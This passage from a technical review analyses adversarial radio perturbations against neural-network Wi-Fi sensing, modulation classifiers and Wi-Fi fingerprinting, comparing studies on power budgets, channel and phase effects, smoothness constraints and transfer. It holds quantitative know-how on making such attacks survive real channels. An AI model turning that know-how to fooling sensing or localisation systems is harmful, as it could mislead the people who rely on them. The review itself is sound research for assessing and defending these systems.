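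These were all simulations. Sandler and colleagues later measured bit errors after real transmission, with the perturbation 14 dB below the signal. The perturbation raised the bit error rate by less than 1% compared with noise of equal strength, averaged over their modulations. However, they connected the two radios' clocks by cable and used a simple receiver that they describe as less capable than a state-of-the-art one.

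*Practical Defense Against Adversarial WiFi Sensing*, by Shankar and Chakraborty, later applied the idea to Wi-Fi sensing and limited the change in the link's SNR instead of the SPR. The perturbations were meant to stop an eavesdropper from using CSI to work out which of 100 positions in a room it occupied, and they reduced its accuracy from 98% to 17%. The paper gives the median change in SNR as 1 dB in one place and 1.8 dB in another. A Wi-Fi link's modulation and code rate depend on its SNR, and in the paper's table the setting changes about every 5 dB. If a link is equally likely to be anywhere within a 5 dB band, a fall of 1 dB moves it to a slower setting 20% of the time, and a fall of 1.8 dB does so 36% of the time.

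Their SNR estimate uses only the total energy of the CSI. A perturbation could move energy from some subcarriers to others without changing this total, leaving some subcarriers too weak to carry data. They applied the perturbations to recorded CSI and left transmission on Wi-Fi hardware for other work, so their figures for the link are predictions.

### Scaled pilots

An energy budget fits particularly badly when the attacker controls the sensing transmitter and multiplies the pilot x by a factor α. The perturbation is then

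δ = αx − x = (α − 1)x

If α is the same for every pilot value, the SPR is −20 log₁₀|α − 1|. The table also gives the SPR over a whole packet whose pilot carries 5% of the energy.

| α | Pilot energy sent, compared with normal | SPR on the pilot | SPR on the packet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 81% | 20 dB | 33 dB |
| 0.5 | 25% | 6 dB | 19 dB |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.9 dB | 13.9 dB |
| 1.5 | 225% | 6 dB | 19 dB |

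Measured by the SPR on the pilot, α = 0.1 is an extremely strong attack. But the transmitter sends less energy than usual, and the change affects only a small part of the packet. Halving the pilot's amplitude and raising it by half have the same SPR, although the first reduces the pilot's energy and the second more than doubles it.

An attack can have no effect even when the ratio is 0 dB. Rotating the phase of every pilot value by 60° produces a perturbation as large as the pilot itself, but a system that uses only CSI amplitudes receives the same input as before. A constant α also has no effect on software that rescales each packet to a standard strength. To mislead such software, the attacker has to vary α across subcarriers.

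The data in the packet are unchanged, but the receiver decodes them with the wrong channel estimate. With α = 0.5, it divides by half the true channel and gets every data symbol at twice the correct amplitude. It can still decode BPSK and QPSK, whose bits don't depend on amplitude, but not 16-QAM. Packet loss, which experiments on pilot attacks have measured directly, therefore depends on the modulation as well as on α.

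Gopalakrishnan and Hailes treat added perturbations as the more general case, because scaling a pilot x by α is the same as adding (α − 1)x. The algebra is correct, but a budget on the perturbation then rules out many values of α. Suppose CSI amplitudes have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the software standardises them with values fixed during training. Setting α to 0.9 lowers a typical amplitude by 0.07, or 0.7 standard deviations. The SPR on the standardised data is then about 3 dB, which is below 5 dB, the loosest budget in their study. Their digital tests therefore do not cover this modest change to the pilot, even though those tests let the attacker change every CSI value separately.

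### The case for keeping the ratio

The ratio is still useful because it is tied to energy, as Gopalakrishnan and Hailes argue. A transmitter has limited power, and Flowers and colleagues note that any power it uses for the perturbation is unavailable for the message. Researchers can also calculate the ratio without knowing the modulation, the code or the receiver's design. It gives an attack algorithm a simple limit, and it lets researchers compare an attack with noise of equal energy.

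Bit error rate is closer to what users of a link care about, but it is harder to compare between studies. An attack that is harmless to coded QPSK may ruin 64-QAM, and a change of code rate can reverse the result. Bit error rate also matters little for attackers who don't mind losing packets, or for radar that carries no data. For attacks that must preserve communication, Hameed and colleagues plot both the eavesdropper's accuracy and the bit error rate against the SPR.

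## What happens to a perturbation between the antenna and the model?

An attacker designs a perturbation for the numbers that enter a model, but those numbers differ from the ones the attacker transmits. If a separate device in the room sends the perturbation δ, the victim's receiver picks up

r = h_t x + h_a δ + n

where x is the legitimate signal, h_t its channel, h_a the channel from the attacker's antenna, and n noise. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers*, use this model in simulations, with a separate complex number in each channel for every entry of the signal. They assume that the perturbation arrives in step with the signal. Without that assumption, errors in timing and frequency change δ further, and the receiver then processes all of r before the model gets it.

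### Along the signal chain

The table follows a perturbation from a separate transmitter to a Wi-Fi sensing model.

| Stage | Effect on the perturbation | Can the attacker predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's converter, filters and amplifier | Loss of sharp jumps and tall peaks | Yes, by measuring the equipment |
| Attacker's path | New strength and phase on each subcarrier | Only by measuring the channel |
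| Timing error | Phase shift that grows across subcarriers | Hardly, without a shared clock |
| Carrier-frequency offset | Phase that turns steadily over time | Partly, but small errors add up |
| Receiver's gain control | Same scaling for signal and perturbation | Roughly |
| Quantisation | Rounding error that resembles noise | Its size, but not its values |
| CSI estimation | Division by the pilot | Yes, because the standard fixes the pilot |
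| Filtering and normalisation | Loss of very fast and constant parts | Only with knowledge of the software |

Flowers and colleagues list filters, amplifiers and converters among the obstacles to an attack by radio. One of their perturbations had a boxy shape with abrupt jumps because the fast gradient sign method uses equal steps. The jumps contain frequencies outside the channel, which filters remove. But hardware doesn't always weaken an attack. In the live experiment by Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, the smallest perturbations succeeded more often than in the team's calculations on stored data. The team attributes the minor differences between the live and calculated results to effects such as non-linear converters and frequency offsets.

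Timing errors are harder to allow for. A delay of Δt shifts the phase of a subcarrier at frequency f by 360° · fΔt. If the perturbation arrives 50 nanoseconds late, this adds a phase difference of 5.6° between neighbouring Wi-Fi subcarriers and about 290° between the two ends of a 20 MHz channel. The usual phase correction fits a line to the combined CSI, which mostly reflects the legitimate signal, so it doesn't remove the timing difference between the two signals.

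Cao and colleagues argue that sensing software already corrects frequency offsets, so an attacker only has to deal with a phase shift that is constant across packets. This assumption is generous because the receiver can correct only an offset shared by the whole signal, and the attacker and the legitimate transmitter have separate oscillators. If their frequencies differ by one part in a million, or 5 kHz at 5 GHz, the perturbation's phase makes five full turns relative to the signal between packets 1 ms apart. To keep the phase within 60° for 20 ms, the attacker would have to match the frequency to about 8 Hz, less than two parts in a billion.

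Gain control does not change the SPR because it scales the signal and the perturbation equally. A perturbation at 10 dB SPR adds 0.4 dB to the received power, so the gain hardly changes. Receivers set the gain during the short burst before the pilot, so a perturbation confined to the pilot arrives too late to affect it.

Quantisation matters mainly for very small perturbations. An ideal 8-bit converter makes rounding errors about 50 dB below the strongest sine wave it can handle. Wi-Fi signals have tall peaks, so their average power must stay perhaps 10 dB below that level, which leaves 40 dB between the signal and the rounding error. A perturbation at 40 dB SPR is then no stronger than the rounding error, while one at 20 dB has 100 times the energy of that error.

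Software can remove much more of a perturbation. Human movement shifts the signal's frequency by at most about 30 Hz, according to Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues, so a sensing system can discard faster changes. At 1,000 packets a second, CSI can contain variations up to 500 Hz. If a perturbation changed at random from packet to packet, keeping only frequencies below 30 Hz would leave about 6% of its energy, a loss of 12 dB.

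Noise can also undo an attack without removing any of the perturbation. Flowers and colleagues added random noise to a BPSK signal that a classifier had mislabeled because of a perturbation at 10 dB SPR. Noise with about half the perturbation's power was enough on average to restore the correct label. Their QPSK example became more sensitive to noise but stayed misclassified, and their 8PSK and 16-QAM examples showed no such effect.

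### Why phase matters

For a complex number, the direction of a gradient step is a phase. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the model's input, and suppose that the perturbation has the same shape as g but arrives with a phase error θ on every entry. To first order, the loss changes by

Re(e^(jθ) Σ g_k* δ_k) = ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos θ

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. The error turns each number without changing its size, so the SPR stays exactly the same.

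At 5 GHz, an error of 1 cm in the length of the attacker's path is a sixth of a wavelength, or 60°, which halves the perturbation's first-order effect on the model because cos 60° is one half. The attacker could make up for this by doubling the amplitude, which takes 6 dB more power. At 1.5 cm the error is 90° and the first-order effect disappears, whatever the power. At 3 cm it is 180°, and the perturbation makes the model more confident in the correct answer. If every phase is equally likely, the first-order effect averages to zero, but a third of the time the error is within 60° and the attack keeps at least half its effect.

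Sensing software that discards phase and keeps only CSI amplitudes has the same sensitivity. If a perturbation adds a small complex number a to the channel estimate H, the amplitude becomes

|H + a| ≈ |H| + |a| cos φ

where φ is the angle between a and H. The same perturbation can therefore raise the amplitude, lower it or leave it almost unchanged.

Phase errors that differ from entry to entry weaken the attack even more. With 128 complex entries of equal importance and an independent random phase on each, the typical first-order effect is 1/√(2 × 128), or 6%, of the intended one. The perturbation would then do no more than random noise of the same energy, and the attacker would need 24 dB more power to recover the intended effect.

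The 1 cm example assumes that the whole path changes length, as it would if the attacker's antenna moved. A person walking through the room changes only some of the reflections. If those reflections carry 1% of the energy on the attacker's path, they shift the phase of the received signal by up to about 6° in either direction. In a room with a strong direct path, a channel measurement could therefore stay useful for some time.

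### Shared and separate channels

An attacker at the sensing transmitter avoids most of these problems. Everything that happens on the way affects the pilot x and the added perturbation b alike, so with a single transmitting antenna the relative change in the CSI on each subcarrier stays b/x, whatever the channel. For a separate transmitter, the relative change is

h_a δ / (h_t x)

which depends on both channels. Suppose the SPR is 20 dB on average. On a subcarrier where reflections weaken the legitimate signal by 15 dB and leave the attacker's alone, the SPR is 5 dB. Where the reverse happens, it is 35 dB. The attacker's careful distribution of energy across subcarriers doesn't survive, even if the total arrives as planned.

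With several transmitting antennas, the shared channel no longer guarantees the same result. If two antennas send at once on the same subcarrier, the relative change is

(h₁b₁ + h₂b₂) / (h₁x₁ + h₂x₂)

and again depends on the channels, unless the attacker changes both signals by the same factor. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues avoid this problem because Wi-Fi gives the antennas orthogonal pilots, from which the receiver can estimate each antenna's channel separately.

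A shared channel also doesn't guarantee that the model will respond as the attacker planned. Flowers and colleagues' attacker perturbs its own transmission, so a frequency offset at the receiver rotates the signal and the perturbation together. An offset of 0.1% of the sampling rate still made the classifier about 10% more accurate on adversarial examples. Over the 128 samples that their standard classifier takes in, this offset adds up to a rotation of 46°. The classifier responds differently to the rotated signal, so a perturbation computed for the original works less well. A Wi-Fi model that uses only amplitudes would not be affected by a rotation shared by the signal and the perturbation.

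### Old measurements, unknown windows and extra antennas

Even an attacker with perfect hardware has only past measurements of the channel. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues estimate that CSI stays usable for 20 ms at 5 GHz when someone moves at 1.5 m/s, the time it takes to move half a wavelength. At 2.4 GHz it is about 42 ms. Their system computes a new perturbation up to 50 times a second from the last five measurements, and each computation takes 0.6 ms. An outdated measurement makes the perturbation less suitable and, if the attacker uses a separate transmitter instead of the sensing transmitter, also spoils any correction for the attacker's own channel.

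The attacker also may not know when the model's input begins and ends. The activity classifiers in the same study use 1.6 or 2 seconds of CSI, or a length that varies with the activity, at 100 to 1,000 measurements a second. An attack computed on a complete recording tends to concentrate its energy at the moments that most affect the surrogate's output. One of the rival attacks put much of its energy into about 0.4 seconds of a person standing up. A classifier whose window misses those moments receives a much weaker perturbation than the reported ratio suggests. Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues' generator can't place such peaks in advance because it uses only recent CSI, and its more even output is better suited to an unknown window.

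Extra receiving antennas create a different problem. On each subcarrier, a transmitter with one antenna can choose one change b to the pilot, while a receiver with three antennas makes three channel estimates. Let h be the list of the three channels and a the list of changes that the attacker would like to make. In general no b produces all three, so Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues choose the one that comes closest:

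b = x (h · a) / ‖h‖²

If the desired changes were unrelated to the channels, this would preserve a third of their energy on average, a loss of 4.8 dB. The measured loss was smaller. Compared with a hypothetical attacker who could send a separate pilot to each receiving antenna, the researchers' method needed less than 1.9 dB more to reach a 50% success rate and less than 0.1 dB more to reduce the classifier to guessing.

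A defender can still use this limit. A change to the pilot multiplies the CSI at every receiving antenna by the same factor, 1 + b/x, so the ratio of the CSI at any two antennas stays the same. The attack would therefore not affect software that used only these ratios. But the ratios would not cancel a perturbation from a separate transmitter, because it reaches the antennas through different channels.

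### Correcting for a known channel

Modulation classifiers make a good worked example because they take r as input without CSI estimation. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues simulate a classifier that uses 128 complex samples to distinguish 11 modulations at an SNR of 10 dB. They extend *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* and keep its model of path loss, shadowing and Rayleigh fading.

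They first test an attacker who ignores the channel h_a and sends the perturbation that would work best at the classifier's input. At low perturbation power, accuracy stays close to its level without an attack. They attribute this to the channel changing both the perturbation's phase and its strength, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. Their formula also applies path loss directly to the amplitude, which makes the loss in power 54 dB at the simulated distance. Sinha and Soysal, in *Channel Aware Adversarial Attacks are Not Robust*, apply the square root of the path loss instead and get 27 dB. They also point out that in their own simulations, only the attack designed for the channel raises its transmit power with distance. Some of the gap between it and the attack that ignores the channel therefore comes from power alone.

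An attacker who knows the channel h_a can divide each entry of the perturbation by it. The perturbation then arrives with the intended shape, but most of the power goes into entries that the channel weakens. The attacker can instead multiply each entry of the gradient by the complex conjugate of the channel, which also corrects the phase but puts more power where the channel is strong.

Suppose two entries matter equally to the classifier, and the channel passes the first at full amplitude and the second at a tenth. With one unit of transmit power, division gives both entries a received amplitude of 0.1, for a total effect of 0.2. Multiplication by the conjugate gives them 0.995 and 0.01, for a total of about 1. Multiplication therefore has about five times the effect, and division would need 14 dB more power to match it. Multiplication also clearly outperformed division in the simulations.

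Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues also try a compromise that multiplies the planned perturbation by

h_a* / (|h_a|² + λ)

With λ = 0 this is division by the channel, and as λ grows it approaches multiplication by the conjugate. The attacker's power limit determines λ. At most power levels, the best attack tested was an untargeted one that used the conjugate. An untargeted attack can take any direction that raises the loss, while a targeted attack has only ten directions to choose from, one for each wrong label.

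A perturbation is specific to the channel it was designed for. When the researchers added a second receiver, an attack designed for the first had no effect on the second. A single transmission could fool both if the attacker took both channels into account when calculating it, and this worked better than adding together two separately designed perturbations. The attacker then has to divide a fixed amount of power between the two targets.

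All of this assumes that the attacker can measure h_a. Cao and colleagues propose estimating it from the attacker's own exchanges with the Wi-Fi access point, because a radio path is the same in both directions. However, a device's transmitting and receiving circuits add different phases. Any phase error θ that this leaves in the estimate multiplies the attack's effect by cos θ.

### Designing for an unknown channel

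An attacker who can't measure the channel can look for a perturbation that works on many possible ones. The general method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average loss over random distortions:

maximise E_T[L(h_t x + T(δ), c)]

where c is the correct label and T a random channel, delay or phase shift. At each step the attacker's computer draws some distortions, applies them to δ, and adjusts δ to raise the average.

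How much of its effect a perturbation loses depends on the range of distortions. If the phase error is equally likely to be anywhere within ±Φ, the average first-order effect is sin Φ/Φ of the effect without phase error, with Φ in radians.

| Range of phase error | Average first-order effect | Extra power needed |
|---|---|---|
| ±30° | 95% | 0.4 dB |
| ±60° | 83% | 1.6 dB |
| ±90° | 64% | 3.9 dB |
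| ±120° | 41% | 7.7 dB |
| ±180° | 0% | No amount is enough |

An attack is still possible in the last row's case. Pushes in opposite directions may produce different wrong labels, which helps an untargeted attack but not a targeted one. Large perturbations also have effects that don't cancel. Averaged over all phases, |H + a| exceeds |H| by about |a|²/(4|H|), which is only 0.25% of the signal's amplitude at an SPR of 20 dB but 10% at 4 dB. Attacks with loose budgets can therefore work much better with unknown phases than attacks with tight ones.

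Bahramali and colleagues consider phase synchronisation unrealistic because it would probably require close coordination with the devices under attack. They train a network to generate universal perturbations, applying a random phase shift to each one during training. In their simulations, these perturbations cut a modulation classifier's accuracy from 69% to 23%, even though the receiver estimated and subtracted them. However, the phase shift is the same for every entry of a perturbation, so the test doesn't include fading that varies across the signal or a delay that shifts each subcarrier's phase by a different amount.

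Cao and colleagues also draw a random phase and apply it to all the packets that one perturbation covers. They search for perturbations with a particle swarm, which repeatedly moves a group of candidates towards the best ones found so far, and keep the candidate that best withstands the distortions. In tests with software-defined radios, they report that allowing for desynchronisation lowered the accuracy of four sensing applications by a further 35 to 60 percentage points. This is direct evidence that the correction matters outside a simulation. However, their training did not allow for phase drift between packets.

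Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues use a simpler method when the attacker knows only the channel's statistics. They compute a perturbation for each of many random channels and combine them by principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most. If the phases are independent and uniformly random, these perturbations have little in common for the method to extract.

To make a universal perturbation, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues computed perturbations for 40 signals collected beforehand and used a neural network to extract what they had in common. When the attacker knew the exact channel, this universal perturbation outperformed attacks that had the exact input but only the channel's statistics. At high power, it also outperformed the targeted attack that had both the exact input and the exact channel but divided its perturbation by the channel. Knowing the channel helped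 this attacker more than knowing the signal. The advantage also depended on the surrogate model. An attack using a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim's model performed about as well as an attack with limited channel information, but when the surrogate had an extra layer, the attack was only comparable at high power to one that ignored the channel.

A perturbation that works on most inputs may still fail if it starts at the wrong moment. Flowers and colleagues note that an attack from a separate transmitter must work at any time shift. The attacker can include random shifts in training or repeat a short pattern. In the extreme case, the perturbation is constant, with the same values at every time step. For a recording of 250 steps, this would reduce the effect by a factor of about √250, or 16 (a loss of 24 dB), if the gradient's directions at different steps were unrelated.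 Neighbouring steps in real recordings are related, so the loss should be smaller. Software that subtracts each recording's average would remove a constant perturbation, but a short repeating pattern could survive.

Sinha and Soysal calculate what happens when the attacker gets the distance wrong. Their attacker aims for a perturbation as strong as the noise, which at an SNR of 10 dB means an SPR of 10 dB. An attacker with full knowledge of the channel adjusts the transmit power to the actual distance. An attacker who knows only the channel's statistics assumes a distance of 10 and always transmits at 4 dB on the study's scale. The last column gives the approximate resulting SPR.

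| Actual distance | Power with known channel | Power with statistics only | SPR with statistics only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 dB | 4 dB | −18 dB |
| 4 | −7 dB | 4 dB | −1 dB |
| 10 | 4 dB | 4 dB | 10 dB |
| 64 | 26 dB | 4 dB | 32 dB |
| 100 | 30 dB | 4 dB | 36 dB |

The attack succeeds at short distances, but the perturbation is far stronger than planned and easier to detect. At long distances, the attack fails. At or below the intended strength, it already failed when the distance was 20 instead of 10, although doubling the distance weakens the perturbation by only about 8 dB. The attack also fails if the attacker underestimates how quickly power falls with distance. With a path-loss exponent of 3.8 instead of 2.7, it would need 15 dB of transmit power instead of 4 dB.

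Distance is one of the easier unknowns to correct for, since an attacker who can receive the victim's transmissions can estimate the path loss from their strength, though not the phase. Even in a channel with shadowing and fading but no path loss, Sinha and Soysal's attack performed much worse when it used channel statistics than when it used the actual channel.

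## How much do digital attacks lose when they must look like radio signals?

An attacker who edits stored CSI can use the gradient to raise one value and lower the next. CSI measured in a real room rarely varies this way, because neighbouring subcarriers follow the same reflections and weaken by similar amounts, and a person hardly moves in the few milliseconds between packets. A digital attack may therefore rely on patterns that a receiver would never measure.

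Gopalakrishnan and Hailes tested this by running attacks with and without a rule that keeps the perturbation smooth, under the same SPR limits. They first posted their benchmark in November 2025 and later revised it with different models and data. In the revised version, they attacked five types of neural network, from a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in structure for time or neighbouring frequencies, to sequence models and designs from image recognition. They used two dataset families, NTU-Fi and CSI-Bench, each covering both activity recognition and identifying people. NTU-Fi includes six activities and the gaits of 14 people. The SPR limits were 40, 20, 10 and 5 dB.

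### How the smoothness rule works

After each step of projected gradient descent, the software smooths the perturbation over frequency, time and antennas, and then checks its size. For frequency, it replaces the change on subcarrier i with a weighted sum of the changes on all subcarriers:

δ_i ← Σ_j C_ij δ_j, with C_ij = exp(−(2πτ|f_i − f_j|)²)

Here τ is the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the reflections arrive. For an illustrative delay spread of 50 nanoseconds, the weight is 0.99 for neighbouring Wi-Fi subcarriers, 0.38 for subcarriers ten apart, and 0.02 for subcarriers twenty apart. With these weights, a change that alternates between up and down from one subcarrier to the next almost disappears.

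The software then averages each value with those just before and after it, because the speed of human movement limits how fast CSI can change. It measures how CSI in clean recordings varies between antennas and mixes the perturbation to match. The first version of the benchmark also penalised perturbations that made the CSI statistically different from clean recordings.

The last step enforces the budget. The first version rescaled every perturbation to the full norm ε, while the revised version only shrinks those that exceed ε. A smoothed perturbation could therefore end up weaker than the free one as well as smoother. The frequency step makes this less likely because it enlarges slow variations. In the 50-nanosecond example, a change that is equal on all subcarriers grows about 18-fold.

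To first order, an unconstrained perturbation of norm ε can raise the loss by at most ε‖g‖, where g is the gradient of the loss. If the perturbation must be smooth, and smooth patterns hold a share q of the gradient's energy, the maximum falls to ε‖g‖√q. With q = 10%, the attack has 32% of its unconstrained effect, and the attacker needs 10 dB more power to make up the difference. A model that responds mainly to slow changes in the CSI has a high q, so requiring smoothness weakens the attack only slightly.

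The smoothing rule may be stricter than the physics requires, so some of the measured loss may come from the procedure. A true projection would leave a perturbation unchanged once it was smooth enough, but this one smooths it again after every step. The first version ran 100 steps, and smoothing 100 times with the same Gaussian curve is equivalent to smoothing once with a curve ten times as wide. What remains of the early steps is then almost uniform across NTU-Fi's 114 subcarriers, but reflections in a room don't have to be that uniform.

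### White-box results

The table gives the mean success rates from the revised version.

| Task | Attack | Data | Free | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity recognition | Untargeted | NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| Activity recognition | Untargeted | CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Identification | Targeted | CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% |

For activity recognition, smoothing cut the attack's success rate by about half on NTU-Fi and three quarters on CSI-Bench. But the systems still got a fifth or a quarter of activities wrong, which is a serious problem.

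Each mean pools five models and four budgets, and success rates vary widely across these settings. A mean of 27.1% could come from an attack that works about a quarter of the time at every budget, or from one that never works at 40 or 20 dB but works 54% of the time at the two looser budgets. The second attack would be a much greater threat to a system whose attacker has ample power. In the first version, projected gradient descent had a mean success rate of 47.6% on NTU-Fi activities, with a standard deviation of 41.1 points. The largest possible standard deviation for rates between 0% and 100% is about 50 points, so many of the rates must have been near 0% or 100%.

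Targeted identification success rose from 2.2% to 5.4% when perturbations had to be smooth. The free attack could have used any smooth perturbation within the budget, so its search must have missed some that would have worked. Smoothing probably steered the search away from poor solutions, though with rates this low, chance may account for some of the difference.

The revised version also concludes that identification resists attack much better than activity recognition. But it compares targeted attacks on identification with untargeted attacks on activity recognition, and targeted attacks are harder. The first version reports both kinds of attack on both NTU-Fi tasks. Untargeted attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time on activity recognition and 57.4% on identification, a gap of 4 points. Targeted attacks succeeded 47.6% and 33.8% of the time, a gap of 14 points. Comparing different kinds of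 attack across the tasks, as the revised version does, would have made the gap 28 points. On CSI-Bench the gap is 73 points, so the difference between targeted and untargeted attacks probably doesn't explain all of it.

### Transfer and universal perturbations

The first version included six models and three data sets: the two NTU-Fi sets and UT-HAR, which has seven activities. Three models were compact, with 29,000 to 82,000 parameters, and three were larger, with 227,000 to 11 million. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes computed free perturbations on one model and tried them on another. The table shows how often the untargeted attacks transferred.

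| Surrogate and victim | 10 dB | 20 dB | 40 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compact | 83.2% | 57.1% | 4.1% |
| Both larger | 16.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Compact to larger | 9.6% | 0.6% | 0.01% |
| Larger to compact | 16.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

The compact models all used the same kind of encoder, the part of the network that compresses the CSI before classification, so a perturbation that misled one model's encoder had a good chance of working on the others. An attacker who has to guess the victim's architecture would do much worse.

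Yin and colleagues found far better transfer with universal perturbations. They trained surrogates on sign-language gestures recorded in a home and attacked models trained on laboratory recordings. The two environments differed so much that a model trained on the home recordings recognised only 9% of the laboratory gestures. Yet at 18 dB SPR, the universal perturbations succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across 16 pairings of four architectures. Part of the difference may come from the task, since a model that separates 276 gestures has less room between labels than one that separates six activities. Yin and colleagues also count the constant part of the CSI as signal, which makes 18 dB a looser budget than in the benchmark.

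For universal perturbations, the first version of the benchmark tested smoothing separately from a second restriction, averaging the updates over each batch of samples. Averaging prevents a perturbation from fitting the quirks of individual recordings. The mean success rates at 10 dB were as follows.

| | No averaging | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 48.3% | 31.7% |
| Smoothed | 22.4% | 0.8% |

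Averaging updates is a choice about how to compute the perturbation, and radio does not force an attacker to make it. The relevant fall is therefore from 48.3% to 22.4%, close to the halving reported in the revised version for white-box attacks on NTU-Fi activities. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes instead treat both restrictions as part of realism and emphasise the fall to 0.8%.

### What changed in the revision

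The first version reported that smoothing and the statistical penalty together almost completely neutralised white-box attacks. On NTU-Fi activities, they cut the mean success rate of projected gradient descent from 47.6% to 0.2%. In the revised version, the rate fell from 53.5% to 27.1%, a much smaller reduction that left the attack succeeding more than a quarter of the time.

The models, budgets and attack goals changed between versions, so the reason for the difference isn't clear. In the first version, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes observed that the constrained perturbations resembled random noise. Smoothing should produce slow, regular variations, so the noise may mean that the constrained search was working badly and no longer following the gradient.

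The first version found larger models more robust than compact ones. On NTU-Fi activities, attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time against the larger models and 41.7% against the compact ones. The revised version instead finds simple architectures more robust than complex ones. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because the compact and larger models in the first version also had different encoders, and the revised version counts the multilayer perceptron as simple although it has the most parameters of the five models.

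### Which perturbations can a radio produce?

The revised version concludes from the drop in success that unconstrained digital attacks substantially overestimate what an attacker could do over the air. That conclusion depends on whether the smoothness rule separates perturbations a radio can produce from those it can't.

Pierazzi and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish feature-space attacks, which change the numbers a model reads, from problem-space attacks, which change the real object from which software computes those numbers. For Wi-Fi sensing, the object is a transmission and the numbers are the processed CSI. Researchers can add constraints in feature space to rule out numbers that no real object would produce. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes assume their rule does this, but acknowledge that it is a stand-in they haven't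 checked against over-the-air data.

The rule excludes some perturbations that a radio can easily produce. Suppose an attacker who controls the sensing transmitter raises the pilot on every odd subcarrier and lowers it on every even one. The transmitter can send this pattern directly, but a natural reflection could cause it only by arriving 1.6 microseconds late, after a detour of 480 m, which is impossible in a room. The receiver's filters don't remove the pattern, because the out-of-band filtering that Flowers and colleagues describe affects only frequencies outside the channel, and these pilots are inside it.

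The rule also allows perturbations that this attacker can't produce. A transmitter with one antenna changes the CSI at all of the receiver's antennas by the same factor. The benchmark's smoothing makes the changes more alike across antennas on average but doesn't enforce a common factor, so a perturbation that raises the CSI at one antenna and lowers it at another can satisfy the rule.

Smoothness is better justified as a way to avoid detection, since a defender who knows what natural CSI looks like could flag a jagged recording. But a receiver without such a detector would pass the jagged CSI to the model. The benchmark therefore shows that attacks on activity recognition weaken when they have to resemble natural changes in the channel, but not how much they weaken when they only have to be transmissible.

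Other studies define physical realism differently. *CITADEL* (2026), which describes a system for detecting jamming in industrial networks from CSI, calls a perturbation physically realisable if it is small enough. The largest budget in its tests is 0.10, because bigger changes would exceed the variation observed in the channel and stand out. This criterion limits a perturbation's size but not its shape, so it can accept a jagged perturbation that the benchmark would smooth away.

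*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from digital tests. It studies neural networks that decode communication signals, and its simulations add the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas. A real jammer would have to transmit through its own channel, which restricts the perturbations that can arrive. Because the simulations omit that channel, the paper claims only a weakness in the receiver model, not a realisable over-the-air attack.

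### Smooth attacks that still work

One hardware constraint is that all receiving antennas share the same pilot. Under this constraint, Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues' attacker had to strengthen the perturbation by less than 1.9 dB to keep a 50% success rate. Measuring the loss in decibels is more useful than measuring the drop in success rate, because an attacker can translate decibels into transmit power.

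Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-The-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Wi-Fi Fingerprinting*, built an attack that obeys the shared-antenna constraint and is also smooth. The target is an access point that uses a neural network to locate a device from the CSI amplitudes of its packets. The attacker is the device itself, which has access to the neural network's weights. It multiplies each subcarrier by a factor between 0.85 and 1.15. Because it applies the same factors to the pilot and the data, the access point can still decode the message.

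To choose the factors γ, their system minimises

J(γ) + β‖Δγ‖

where J is the attacker's goal, such as bringing the estimated position close to a chosen spot. Δγ lists the differences between neighbouring subcarriers, and β sets how heavily to penalise them. The attacker can't measure the CSI that the access point receives, so it optimises the factors on the similar CSI of packets travelling the other way.

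The researchers first multiplied the factors into CSI recorded in a 12 by 18 m meeting room. At about 19 dB SPR, untargeted attacks succeeded 93.4% of the time and targeted attacks 73.0%, averaged over two networks. A targeted attack succeeded if the estimated location was within 0.75 m of the chosen spot, which happened for only 0.1% of samples without an attack. When the researchers transmitted altered packets in a corridor, the rates were 99.5% and 71.6% at about 18 dB, though this test used different radios, closer spots and a stricter limit of 0.3 m.

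A perturbation can therefore be smooth across frequency, identical on all antennas and about 19 dB below the signal, and still make a network give the answer the attacker chose. This is strong evidence against the idea that physical constraints make attacks weak in general. It doesn't contradict the benchmark's figures, because the input is a single snapshot of 112 numbers rather than a recording of movement, so the perturbation didn't have to be smooth over time. Xiao and colleagues also didn't run the attack without the smoothness penalty at the same SPR, which would have shown how much the penalty weakened the attack.

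A black-box test did include random factors. In this test, the attacker computed the perturbation on one network and used it on the other. The strongest random factors ranged from 0.55 to 1.45, which works out to about 12 dB SPR. The crafted perturbations did better than these random factors on one network and about as well on the other, with much less energy, so most of their effect must have come from their shape, even though they had to be smooth.

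### Is a digital attack an upper limit?

Yin and colleagues call the digital attack the worst case, much as Gopalakrishnan and Hailes treat it as an upper limit on physical damage.

Digital attacks set an upper limit on the success of physical attacks if the size of the digital perturbation is unrestricted. That limit is uninformative, because an attacker who can rewrite the model's input at will could replace a recording of a fall with one of someone walking and succeed every time. Adding a budget means the limit no longer covers physical perturbations larger than the budget, and lowering the pilots by 10% can exceed even the loosest budget in the benchmark.

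Even within a budget, a measured success rate is an upper limit only if the search found the best perturbation. The identification result on CSI-Bench shows that it sometimes didn't. *CITADEL* partially checks for this by comparing the fast gradient sign method with projected gradient descent at 10 and 100 steps. All three evaded detection equally often, which the paper takes as a sign that more steps would not find stronger attacks. However, all three follow the same gradient and can miss the same perturbations. A stronger test would also start the free search from the best smooth perturbation, so that its result could never be worse than the smooth one.

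A success rate averaged over five models and four perturbation budgets also necessarily understates the worst case. Someone deciding whether to install a particular system needs to know the highest success rate against that system's model at the largest perturbation an attacker could deliver.

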